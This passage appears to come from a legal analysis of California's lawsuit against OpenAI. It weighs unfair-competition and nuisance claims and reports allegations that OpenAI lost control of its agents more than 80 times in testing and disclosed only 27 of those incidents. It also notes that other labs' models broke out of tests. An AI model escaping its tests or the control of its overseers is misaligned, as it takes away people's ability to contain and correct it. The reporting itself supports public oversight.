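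The two claims would apply to different kinds of tailoring. The unfair competition claim rests largely on the gap between what OpenAI said and what it did, so it suits cases where a company ignored its policies or misled people about what they meant. A developer that had promised less would be less exposed to this claim, which again gives companies a reason to promise little. The nuisance claim concerns the danger itself. If a court accepts it, a developer could be liable for reckless testing whatever its framework contained, or even if it had none. But nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, and applying it to testing AI models is a much less certain argument than a claim about misleading statements.

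OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the Attorney General (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Other developers' models have also broken out of tests, so OpenAI may have a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but this doesn't rebut the allegation that it broke its own policies.

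No court has yet ruled on the allegations. Bonta's office had already served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, and complains that it received little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If the suit goes forward, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal records. These could show which policies, if any, staff thought they were breaking, and whether anyone weighed the cost of following them. The public may never see these records if OpenAI settles first.
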